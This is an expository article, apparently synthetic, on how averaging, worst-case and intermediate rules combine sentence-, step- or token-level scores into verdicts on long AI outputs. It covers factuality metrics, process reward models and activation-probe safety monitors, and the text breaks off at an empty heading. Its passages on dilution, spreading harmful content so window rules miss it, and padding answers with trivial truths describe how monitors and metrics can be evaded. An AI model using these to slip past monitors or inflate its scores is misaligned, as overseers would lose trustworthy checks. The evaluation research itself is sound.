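# Averaging versus worst-case aggregation of local scores on long AI outputs

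## Local scores, whole-output verdicts and the rules that connect them

Software that checks a language model's writing often splits a long answer into *units*, which may be tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), sentences, factual claims or reasoning steps. It gives each unit a number, called a *local score*, and then combines these scores into one judgement on the whole output, called the *verdict*. The function that combines them is an *aggregation rule*.

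The two simplest rules are the average and the *worst-case rule*, which keeps only the most alarming local score. They can give opposite verdicts on the same text. Averaging the scores of four dangerous sentences with those of hundreds of harmless ones nearly erases the signal, an effect called *dilution*. Under the worst-case rule, one sentence that the scorer wrongly rates as dangerous is enough to get a harmless text flagged.

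The problem predates chatbots and also arises in audio recognition, where a label may indicate only that a ten-second clip contains a certain sound, while the software scores every short frame. McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018), in *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*, treated this as *multiple instance learning*, where a bag of items counts as positive if any item in it is positive. Under that convention, taking the maximum of the frame scores is the right rule by definition. Much of the argument about language models concerns whether a long text resembles such a bag.

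### Why checkers work in pieces

Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of local scorer. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing each token. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of a reasoning chain; *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that maps a chain of k steps to k numbers between 0 and 1. An atomic-fact checker splits a text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checks them one at a time. One example is the FActScore metric, which *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tests.

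A local score shows where the fault lies, which a grade for the final answer cannot do. It can also take very little compute. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to spot conversations that might lead to significant harm. Their probes used about a millionth as much compute as language-model monitors of similar accuracy, because a probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway.

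Local scores are also available while the model is still writing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer during generation. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, used local scores to reduce computation. They averaged the model's confidence, meaning how sharply its next-token predictions peak, over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and stopped a reasoning attempt when that average fell below a threshold. This reduced the number of generated tokens by up to 84.7 percent compared with letting every attempt finish. An average over the whole attempt could not have been used to stop it early, because it can't be computed until the attempt ends.

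### What the verdict is for

Averaging seems natural for measuring how often a model gets things wrong, but the result depends on whether the average is taken over claims or responses. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives two rates for each model, the share of claims that are incorrect and the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. These are 4.5 and 4.8 percent for gpt-5-thinking, 12.7 and 22.0 percent for o3, and 12.9 and 20.6 percent for GPT-4o. o3 therefore does slightly better than GPT-4o per claim and slightly worse per response. The gaps are small and the response rate leaves out minor errors, so these figures are weak evidence of which model is better, but they show that the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. When any error counts, claim-level error rates are far lower than response-level ones because most responses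 contain many claims, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* explains.

A single document can use both averages and worst-case rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an average for simulated mental-health conversations, the share of messages that comply with policy. It uses worst-case rules for hallucinations, where it counts whether a response contains any error, and for repeated jailbreak attempts, where the model succeeds only if it withstands all n attempts to talk it out of its safety rules.

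A verdict can also rank candidates. In *best-of-N* selection, a model writes N answers to the same question and the software keeps the one with the highest verdict. Zeng and colleagues, for example, drew 128 candidate solutions per question. *TrajSelector* (2025) scores every reasoning step between 0 and 1, averages the scores and keeps the solution with the highest average. Selection depends only on the order of the candidates, so a rule that rates all of them too low by the same amount still picks the same winner.

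The third use is deciding whether to block an output or escalate it to a more careful check. Here the absolute level of the score does matter, because someone has to set a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes both arrangements for requests that might support a cyberattack. With one threshold, any score above it triggers a safeguard. With two, the system lets low scores pass, treats high scores as attacks and sends everything in between to a language model. The two-threshold system consulted the language model on fewer than 10 percent of cases and still missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. A false alarm that escalates a request uses some extra computation, while one that blocks it outright affects an innocent user.

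### The rules

Suppose an output has n units with risk scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 (harmless) and 1 (alarming). Reward models usually give high scores to good steps, so we define the matching quality score as q = 1 − s.

The *mean* is (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n. Every unit has weight 1/n, so each unit has less influence as the text grows. The *sum* is s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ. If the scores are calibrated probabilities that each unit is bad, the sum is the expected number of bad units, and it rises with length even when no unit is bad.

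The *product* rule applies to quality scores and multiplies them together: q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. If each q is the probability that a step is correct, and steps fail independently, the product is the probability that the whole chain is correct. The product shrinks quickly as the chain gets longer, even when every step is good. A chain of 250 steps that each score 0.95 gets about 0.0000027, which is lower than the score of about 0.000012 for a chain of 100 steps with four at 0.20 and the rest at 0.95.

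Taking the nth root of the product gives the *geometric mean*, (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n), and removes that penalty. *Grounding the Score* (2026), on reward models for reasoning about images, uses the geometric mean for best-of-N because it is sensitive to any single low step. This is true in short chains, where one step at 0.10 among nine at 0.95 lowers the geometric mean from 0.95 to 0.76, but the ordinary mean only to 0.865. If the same bad step is among 199 steps at 0.95, the geometric mean is still 0.94. On long outputs it behaves much like an average, unless a score is very close to zero.

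The worst-case rule takes the *maximum* of the risk scores, max(s₁, …, sₙ), or the *minimum* of the quality scores, min(q₁, …, qₙ). These are equivalent when q = 1 − s, because the highest risk is then one minus the lowest quality, and both come from the same unit. Taking the maximum of the quality scores is a different rule, which scores a chain by its best step. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) tested this rule, and it performed poorly because one good step cannot make up for errors elsewhere.

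The minimum, unlike the product, can be used with scores that don't behave like probabilities. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies step scores when the reward model classifies steps as right or wrong, and takes the minimum when the model can output any real number.

An average can act as a worst-case rule if its threshold is zero. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of invented content in translations from Sinhala to English, computes the share of words in a sentence that a detector flags and compares it with a threshold. The researchers tuned the threshold on validation data, and the best value was zero in all three training runs. One flagged word is therefore enough to flag the whole sentence, however long it is.

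The *top-k mean* lies between the mean and the maximum. It is the average of the k highest risk scores, (s₍₁₎ + … + s₍ₖ₎) / k, where s₍₁₎ ≥ s₍₂₎ ≥ … are the scores in descending order. It equals the maximum when k = 1 and the mean when k = n, the total number of scores. Some designers fix a share of the text instead of a number. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) rates a reasoning trace by the 10 percent of its tokens that the model gave the lowest probability, on the grounds that most of the other tokens are generic.

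A *window rule* averages every run of m consecutive scores and takes the highest average: the maximum over j of (sⱼ₊₁ + … + sⱼ₊ₘ) / m. High scores therefore count for more when they are close together. Fu and colleagues score confidence, where low values are the bad ones, so they take the lowest window average. They also combine the rule with the top-k idea by averaging the lowest 10 percent of windows. Deployed monitors use refinements of the rule, and *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) lists some that soften the final maximum.

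The *softmax-weighted rule* is an average in which alarming scores weigh more:

Σ sᵢ · exp(α sᵢ) / Σ exp(α sᵢ)

In the formula, α is a temperature setting. At α = 0 the formula gives the mean, and as α grows it approaches the maximum. McFee and colleagues wanted it for training, because under a hard maximum only the highest-scoring unit receives a learning signal, and early in training that unit is more or less random. They also proved that with n units, no unit can have a weight above e^α / (e^α + n − 1). With α = 1 and 200 units, that limit is 1.3 percent, compared with 0.5 percent under the plain mean. At a fixed α, the formula therefore gets closer to averaging as the text gets longer, which is why McFee and colleagues let their system learn α from data. A related formula, which *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) calls linear softmax, uses each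 score as its own weight, Σ sᵢ² / Σ sᵢ. In attention weighting, a network learns the weights.

Finally, the *last score* rule uses only sₙ, or qₙ for a reward model. Whether this makes sense depends on what the scores mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points to PRMs whose step score estimates the chance of reaching the correct final answer from that step. Such scores depend on one another, so multiplying them makes no sense, and the final step's score already reflects the whole chain. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) names last, product and minimum as the common choices for PRMs. It adopted the last score after that rule slightly outperformed the product in a best-of-8 test.

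### Three texts of 200 sentences

Suppose a scorer gives ordinary harmless sentences a risk of 0.05 and is run on three texts of 200 sentences each. Text A is harmless, but the scorer misjudges one sentence and gives it 0.90. Text B contains a harmful passage of four adjacent sentences, each scored 0.80. Text C also contains four harmful sentences scored 0.80, but they are spread out so that no four consecutive sentences include more than one of them. For comparison, a clean text scores 0.05 on every sentence.

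Both the false spike and the buried passage are plausible. McKenzie and colleagues wrote a question about taking a food delivery out through emergency exit doors. Their probe classed it as high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when they deleted the word "emergency". They also found that a dangerous request can get a lower score in a harmless setting, such as when instructions for harassing people in the street follow a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary.

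| Rule | Clean text | A: one false spike | B: four adjacent | C: four scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Sum | 10.0 | 10.9 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Geometric mean of quality | 0.950 | 0.939 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Maximum | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Top-4 mean | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best window of four | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Softmax-weighted, α = 5 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
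| Softmax-weighted, α = 10 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The mean correctly ranks B and C above A, but only by about 0.01. A harmless text in which every sentence scores 0.07, perhaps because it discusses chemistry, would rank above both. With the maximum, the harmful passages stand out clearly from the clean text, but the false spike scores even higher, so A ranks first. The top-4 mean reduces the effect of the spike by averaging it with three background sentences, and it treats B and C alike. The window rule also reduces the effect of the spike and still detects B, but it misses C, which scores slightly below the harmless text A.

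At α = 5, the softmax-weighted rule orders the texts as the mean does, but with wider gaps. At α = 10, it orders them as the maximum does. The table omits the last score, which is 0.05 for all four texts if each ends on a harmless sentence.

The top-4 mean does well partly because the example has exactly four harmful sentences. If k were 10 percent of the text, or 20 sentences, B and C would drop to 0.20 and A to 0.09. A ten-sentence window would give B only 0.35. Anyone who uses these rules has to guess how much harmful text to expect.

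No setting can distinguish the false spike in A from a real one. If the spike came from a single sentence with the one detail an attacker needs, the 200 scores would be the same, and so would the verdict under every rule in the table. To tell the two cases apart, a system needs a better scorer or has to read the text itself.

### How to tell whether a rule works

At a given threshold, a detector has two error rates. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, and the *miss rate* is the share of harmful or faulty outputs that it lets through. With a threshold of 0.5 for the four texts, the maximum catches both harmful texts but also flags one of the two harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 50 percent. The window rule raises no false alarms but misses one of the two harmful texts. The mean flags nothing, so it misses both. With a threshold of 0.06, the mean would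 make no mistakes, so comparing the rules at one common threshold would understate how well it can perform.

Developers have to judge how serious false alarms are relative to missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimising a weighted error, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. They gave ordinary traffic the most weight because attacks are very rare in real use. A developer more worried about a single missed attack would choose different weights and might then prefer another rule.

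*AUROC* does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a scorer ranks a random bad output above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect order. The four texts form four such pairs, with B and C each compared against A and the clean text. The mean and the top-4 mean get all four pairs right, for an AUROC of 1.0. The window rule gets three (0.75) and the maximum two (0.5). Adding the harmless text with 0.07 throughout brings the total to six pairs, and the mean falls to 0.67 while the top-4 mean stays at 1.0. The mean had a perfect AUROC on the first four texts despite its thin margins because AUROC measures only order.

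A monitor that watches millions of conversations must raise very few false alarms, but AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Researchers therefore also report *detection at a fixed false alarm rate*, often 1 percent. McKenzie and colleagues report an average AUROC above 0.91 for their probes, yet at a 1 percent false alarm rate their best probe caught only 43 percent of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55 percent. In a million conversations of which 100 are dangerous, that probe would find 43 of the dangerous ones and raise almost 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that probes suit the first stage of a system that escalates flagged cases, where more false alarms are tolerable. For best-of-N, the usual measure is the share of questions on which the selected answer is correct.

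All these measures test the scorer and the rule together, so a rule can look worse than it is when the scorer does not suit it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared probes that read only a text's last token with probes that score every token and keep the maximum. The maximum had the lower AUROC in every case. This is weak evidence against the maximum itself, because the probes were trained only on last tokens, and the paper takes the result to mean that what they learned there does not carry over to other positions.

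### What people disagree about

There are four competing ways to turn local scores into a verdict on the whole output: average them, take the worst one, take the worst few or the worst window, or either learn the weights from data or have a model read the whole text. Their proponents disagree on five questions. Does length mainly hide rare harm or mainly multiply false alarms? Can a later step repair an earlier error? Is one incriminating passage in a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, enough to decide the verdict? Do errors differ so much in severity that counting them equally is misleading? What happens to a rule once developers train a model against it?

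## The case for averaging

The mean is the natural rule for measuring how much of an output is bad, rather than whether any of it is. If a checker marks each claim in an answer 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is the share of claims that are right. That share has the same meaning for an answer of ten claims as for one of two hundred, whereas a sum grows with length, and so does the maximum of noisy scores. The mean also uses every mark, while the minimum is 0 whether an answer has one false claim or thirty.

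### FActScore and the share of supported facts

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) made this case for averaging in *FACTSCORE*, which checks facts in long answers. Some earlier work counted a sentence as correct only if everything in it was correct, but 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Applied to a whole biography, an all-or-nothing rule gives zero whether two thirds of the facts are right or only a tenth.

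To compute their metric, a person or a language model splits the text into atomic facts and checks each one against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia. The score of a response y is then

f(y) = (number of facts in y that the source supports) / (number of facts in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it did not refuse to answer. Every fact has the same weight, which Min and colleagues list as an assumption (tested in a later section). They also assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies because these fit the assumptions fairly well.

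Human annotators applied the method to biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5 percent. The average biography had between 26 and 41 facts, depending on which one wrote it, so an all-or-nothing rule would probably have failed nearly all of them and shown little difference between the three systems.

Average scores are also less comparable when answers differ in length. In the annotations, facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than facts near the beginning for all three systems. A model that stops early can therefore get a better average than one that writes more, even if their first ten facts are equally accurate.

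### Which scoring errors cancel out

Averaging also reduces noise. Suppose the local scores have independent random errors, each with variance σ². The error of the mean of n scores then has variance σ²/n. If single scores are typically off by 0.2, the mean of 100 of them is typically off by 0.02. Taking the maximum lacks this benefit because it tends to select a unit whose score has a large upward error.

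Independence is a strong condition, though. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.1, the typical error for 100 units is about 0.066 instead of 0.02, and it never falls below 0.063 however long the text gets. Some correlation is likely when one checker judges all the claims in an answer using the same retrieved documents. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, meaning error that tends to go in one direction.

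When Min and colleagues automated FActScore, one of their checkers used ChatGPT to judge whether retrieved passages supported each fact, and another combined a small LLaMA model with a second statistical test. The ChatGPT checker was more accurate on individual facts, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts. For biographies written by ChatGPT, the human score was 58.3 percent, the ChatGPT checker's average was 65.1 percent, and the LLaMA checker's was 58.7 percent. The LLaMA checker's average was closer to the human score because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections roughly balanced.

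That balance did not hold for PerplexityAI, where the LLaMA checker's average was 61.6 percent, almost ten points too low, and the ChatGPT checker's was 72.3 percent, less than a point too high. Whether errors cancel depends on the text as well as on the checker. Let p be the share of facts that are supported, r the share of these that the checker wrongly rejects, and a the share of unsupported facts that it wrongly accepts. The average is then off by (1 − p)a − pr. If a and r are both 20 percent, the errors cancel exactly when half the facts are supported, but the average is 8 points too low when 70 percent are.

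Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found a one-sided error in VeriScore, a newer metric that extracts only verifiable claims and checks each against web search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected, so its averages are probably too low. The choice of evidence matters even more. When the researchers checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the scores of models that gave long answers fell by about twenty points and the ranking of models changed. Checking more claims does not correct this problem, because a true claim with no retrieved evidence gets the same label as a false one.

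Bias can matter less when the aim is only to rank models. Both of Min and colleagues' checkers ranked the three systems correctly, and the two checkers' scores correlated at 0.99 across 13 sets of biographies, 12 from models and one from human writers. But this may not always hold, given the reordering that Amatya and colleagues saw.

Errors are more likely to be independent when they come from different kinds of scorer. McKenzie and colleagues used probes to detect high-stakes conversations. For the conversations where a probe was least certain, they also got a score from a language model and averaged the two. Averaging worked more consistently than keeping the higher score or using the language model's score alone. It helped even with some language models that were less accurate than the probe, though one very small model made the results much worse. This result supports the argument about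 noise, but it comes from averaging two scorers on the same conversation, so it doesn't show that one scorer's errors cancel across a text.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

A model can raise its FActScore by stating only the few facts it is most likely to get right, because the score measures *precision* (the share of stated facts that are supported) and not *recall* (the share of the facts worth stating that the answer includes). Min and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended publishing the refusal rate and the average number of facts next to the score.

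Wei and colleagues put both quantities into one number in 2024, as part of a method called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). SAFE splits an answer into claims, rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense alone, removes claims that it judges irrelevant, and checks the rest with Google searches. The final score is called F1@K, where K is the number of supported facts that a full answer should have. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FACTREASONER*, give the definitions. If S of an answer's n claims are supported, then

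precision P = S/n

recall up to K: R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

The last formula is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Suppose a short answer makes 10 claims, all supported, and a long one makes 50, of which 40 are supported.

| Answer | Precision | F1@10 | F1@40 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 10 of 10 supported | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
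| Long: 40 of 50 supported | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The short answer has higher precision. It also has a higher F1@K if ten facts are enough, but the long answer's F1@K is much higher if the reader wants forty.

The recall term does penalise extreme brevity. Amatya and colleagues trained copies of one Llama model with five methods meant to make it more factual. One method, FAITH, left the model writing about one sentence per biography, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. After they removed irrelevant claims, its precision was 0.37, higher than the untrained model's 0.28, but its F1@20 was only 0.04, against the untrained model's 0.33. In *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku was a less extreme case. It had the highest precision on SAFE's test questions, 92.8 percent, but an F1@64 of only 73.5.

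K is hard to choose. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the same comparison, scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Evaluators often set K to the median number of claims that a group of models produces, so adding or removing models changes every model's score. Amatya and colleagues found that such changes could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. *FactAlign* (2024) uses K = 100 and, like SAFE, adds an instruction to give as many details as possible, which makes a high K easier to defend.

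In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) call fixed targets of this kind "inherently brittle", because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. They instead retrieve documents about the question, extract a list of reference facts and measure how many the answer covers. A language model rates each reference fact for relevance and how central it is to the topic, and the recall score can weight facts by these ratings. Precision remains a plain average.

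With this measure, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 33.4 percent and a recall of 7.2 percent on one set of varied writing prompts. Its answers left out most of what the documents contained, which a precision score would not have shown. The measure only reduces the problem of choosing K, because the evaluator still has to decide how many facts belong on the reference list.

### Padding with easy true facts

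Critics of averaging have two main objections. One is dilution, where harmless units hide a few harmful ones. The other is padding, where a writer raises the average by adding true but worthless statements. If 20 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, its precision is 50 percent. Adding 40 trivial truths raises it to 60 out of 80, or 75 percent, without correcting any errors.

F1@K makes padding more rewarding, because the trivial claims count as supported facts and so raise recall too. In this example, F1@64 would rise from 0.38 to 0.83. Recall up to K penalises answers that say too little, but it doesn't measure whether the facts are worth having. Recall against a reference list is harder to inflate. If the original answer covered 30 percent of the listed facts and the padding covered no more of them, F1 would rise only from 0.38 to 0.43, entirely because of higher precision.

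Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, measured how much padding can raise a score. They trained two language models, Mistral-7B and the much older GPT-2, to write biographies full of either obvious statements or repetitions. Their remedy, CORE, filters the claims before they are checked. It weights each claim by how surprising it is given a list of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as that the person exists or breathes, and drops claims that follow from the list. It then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. The final score is still the plain share of supported claims, but only among those selected.

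| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2's empty biographies score far higher than Mistral's ordinary ones without the filter. Applying it lowers the ordinary biographies' scores by only about four points and leaves them clearly higher than those of the empty ones. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it.

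In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false and then added padding. With enough padding, the falsified biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but this never happened when CORE was used. However, the filter also lowered the score of ordinary answers to medical questions from 83.4 to 71.3 percent. It relies on other models to judge whether one claim implies another, and Jiang and colleagues don't guarantee that it stops every trick.

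Padding also occurs when nobody is trying to cheat. For each model that wrote long answers, Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of those answers. Removing these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more varied questions. Those figures are upper limits, because the language model that judged relevance was correct on only 55 percent of the claims it removed. In Min and colleagues' original human ratings, irrelevant facts counted against the score. Their automatic checker tests only whether a fact is true, so it does not penalize irrelevant ones.

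These remedies change how units are chosen and how a complete answer is defined, but they keep the averaging. Padding is therefore a weaker objection to the mean than it first appears, though it does rule out raw precision as the only measure of quality.

### Averages in current use

Companies and researchers still use these averages. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports results on 500 FActScore biography questions and a hallucination rate for real user queries. To get the hallucination rate, xAI computes the percentage of claims with errors in each response and averages these percentages. This *macro-average* gives every response equal weight, whatever its length. If one response has 5 errors in 10 claims and another has none in 90, the macro-average is 25 percent, while pooling all 100 claims gives 5 percent. The macro-average better reflects what a typical user sees in one answer, but pooling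 is better for judging how reliable a typical claim is.

OpenAI's factuality chart for GPT-5 includes the average number of correct claims per response, which helps show whether a model has become more accurate by saying less. On average, gpt-5-thinking gave 7.2 correct claims per response, compared with 7.7 for o3, a small drop next to the large fall in the share of incorrect claims. The comparison between gpt-5-main and GPT-4o is less clear. The error rate for gpt-5-main was 9.6 percent, about a quarter lower than GPT-4o's, but it also gave fewer correct claims, 5.9 instead of 6.8, so some of the improvement may come from leaving things out.

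*FactCorrector* (2026) still defines precision and F1@K as SAFE does. Amatya and colleagues also use both metrics, despite their criticisms, and recommend adding a relevance check, claim counts and refusal rates.

### When the whole conversation matters

Averages suit factuality scores because these scores measure rates. McKenzie and colleagues found that averages also did better than a worst-case rule at detecting dangerous conversations, even though that task seems to suit a worst-case rule better than factuality scoring does.

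They trained their probes on about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o. The model invented pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote messages that someone in each situation might send, in four languages and several tones. They discarded ambiguous examples and those that a simple classifier could classify from word counts alone.

The six test sets came from elsewhere: general chats about harmful requests, conversations in which an assistant uses software tools, medical transcripts, doctor–patient dialogues, mental-health posts and hostile prompts in several languages. The tool-use set is synthetic, and the other five consist of natural text. GPT-4o labelled all six, and the researchers balanced each set so that half the examples were high-stakes. In a shorter post about the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report 86.7 percent agreement between humans and these labels,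 compared with 77.6 percent between human annotators.

Every probe used the activations of one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The six types differed in how they combined the token scores: the mean, the maximum, the last score, the maximum of rolling means over 40 tokens, the softmax-weighted rule with α = 0.2, and attention weighting. These token scores can be any number, so this α is not comparable with the values used for scores between 0 and 1.

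The researchers trained each type three times with different random seeds. Attention, softmax and the mean did best across the test sets and differed little from each other. Attention was ahead on the development data, and softmax was slightly ahead on the final tests. The mean did best when there was little training data, which makes sense because it has no weights to learn. The last-token probe did consistently badly, and the maximum and the maximum of rolling means did worse than the leading three.

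McKenzie and colleagues' explanation is that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. A word such as "launder" may refer to a crime or to washing clothes, depending on the rest of the text. The three best rules use every token, while the maximum depends on the highest-scoring one. The exception was the set of doctor–patient dialogues, where the maximum and the rolling means nearly matched the best probes. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that specific words may determine the stakes in those dialogues. This exception is tentative because the set has only 86 test examples.

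The explanation is plausible, but the maximum probes may have done worse partly because they were harder to train. Under a maximum, only the highest-scoring token provides a learning signal, as McFee and colleagues pointed out for audio. Two of the three winners also gave some tokens more weight than others, so the result is stronger evidence for using the whole text than for weighting tokens equally.

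The task also suited averaging. GPT-4o labelled each conversation as a whole, and "high-stakes" usually describes a situation that runs through the entire text, unlike a request for a weapon recipe in the middle of a long and otherwise harmless document. The training texts had roughly 20 to 200 words and none of the test conversations exceeded 4,000 tokens, so a few dangerous sentences had much less harmless text around them than they would in a book-length input. McKenzie and colleagues' results make a good case for averaging when the evidence is spread through a conversation, but they hardly test the objection that averaging dilutes a few dangerous sentences in a long text.

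## The case for the worst case

Some properties of a text depend on every part of it. A proof is valid only if each step is valid, and a set of dosing instructions is safe only if no line is dangerous. An average score is a poor measure of such properties. If 199 of a proof's 200 steps are valid, the average is 99.5 percent, but the proof is still invalid.

A multi-step argument is valid only if every step is valid, so its validity is what logicians call a *conjunction*. If we score each valid step as 1 and each invalid step as 0, the score for the whole argument is the minimum of the step scores. If we instead score dangerous passages as 1 and harmless ones as 0, the danger of the whole text is the maximum of the passage scores.

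The argument for worst-case aggregation is stronger for proofs than for safety. A proof is valid if every step follows from the ones before it. However, a text can be dangerous even if no single passage is, for example when it spreads a recipe over several harmless-looking paragraphs. A worst-case rule would miss that text even if every local score were accurate.

A solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step, so checking only the final answer does not show whether the reasoning is valid. Such a solution could mislead a student learning the method. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 83 of these solutions and 76 that reach the right answer without a wrong step. Their evaluator uses the lowest step score as the validity score for the whole solution, and its best version separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.91.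 They did not try the mean on the same scores, so the result is better evidence for the step scorer than for taking the minimum.

### The standard multiple-instance assumption

In machine learning, this idea is called the *standard multiple-instance assumption*. It goes back to work on drug activity by Thomas Dietterich, Richard Lathrop and Tomás Lozano-Pérez in 1997. A molecule can take many shapes, and it is active if at least one of them fits the target. Chemists could measure whether a molecule was active but not which shape was responsible, so each molecule was a bag of shapes with a single label. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* writes the assumption as

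y(B) = max{y(x₁), …, y(xₙ)}

Here x₁ to xₙ are the items in bag B, and y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative.

For reasoning chains, "positive" means "contains an error". The paper labels *prefixes* (the chain up to a given step) because the correctness of a single step is hard to define once it builds on a mistake. Every prefix after the first error contains that error, so the labels can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The paper's main analysis leaves out chains that correct themselves, where it is less clear that the labels should stay at 1.

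The assumption is about true labels, but a scorer only estimates them. Even where the assumption holds exactly, the maximum of the estimates may not be the best estimate for the whole output. If the scores are probabilities, the usual way to combine them is to multiply them.

### Product and minimum in early reward models

Suppose a reward model gives step i a probability qᵢ of being correct. The chance that all n steps are correct is

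P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct, given step 1) × … × P(step n correct, given steps 1 to n − 1)

If steps fail independently, each factor is qᵢ, and the chance that every step is correct is q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. If every step also has the same error rate e, that chance is (1 − e)ⁿ. The first error then falls at step t with probability (1 − e)^(t−1) × e, a geometric distribution, as *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out.

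In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024, first released in 2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues made the product the main rule for an early and influential process reward model. They defined a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct. They trained the model on about 800,000 human labels for steps in maths solutions, and for most solutions the labelling stopped at the first mistake. The model therefore learned mainly from steps whose predecessors were all correct, so its scores should be close to the conditional probabilities in the first formula. If they are, the product is reasonable even if errors are not independent.

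Multiplying step scores requires them to be well calibrated, though. Lightman and colleagues noticed that their model was slightly biased towards rating steps as correct. Such errors compound, so if every score is 1 percent too high, the product for 50 steps is 64 percent too high.

The product of the step scores estimates the probability that all the steps are correct. However the steps depend on each other, that probability can't be higher than the probability that the weakest step is correct, so the minimum score is an upper limit on it. The two probabilities are equal only if the other steps are always correct when the weakest one is. In Ought's tutorial *Checking reasoning steps*, the four steps of one argument score 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83, which gives a product of 0.18 and a minimum of 0.51.

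The two rules can also rank solutions differently. Suppose one solution has 30 steps that each score 0.97, and another has four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.50.

| Solution | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps at 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 4 steps at 0.99, one at 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Under the product, many slightly doubtful steps lower the score more than one step that is as likely wrong as right. Under the minimum, the long solution could grow to 300 such steps without its score falling. Which rule is better depends on what a score of 0.97 means. If it means a real 3 percent risk of error, the product is better because it accumulates the risk across steps. If the scorer never gives more than 0.97, even to flawless steps, the product penalises a solution merely for being long.

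Lightman and colleagues tried both the product and the minimum and found only a minor difference in the share of problems solved. They noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) then adopted the minimum, citing Lightman and colleagues.

However, the step scores in Math-Shepherd reflect whether a model can still reach the right answer from that step. To avoid paying for human labels, Wang and colleagues had a language model finish each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step good if at least one attempt reached the right answer. A wrong step that the model can recover from therefore counts as good. The lowest score marks the point where the solution looked least likely to succeed, which may not be where the logic fails, so the conjunction argument only loosely supports taking the minimum of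 these scores.

### Grading all or nothing

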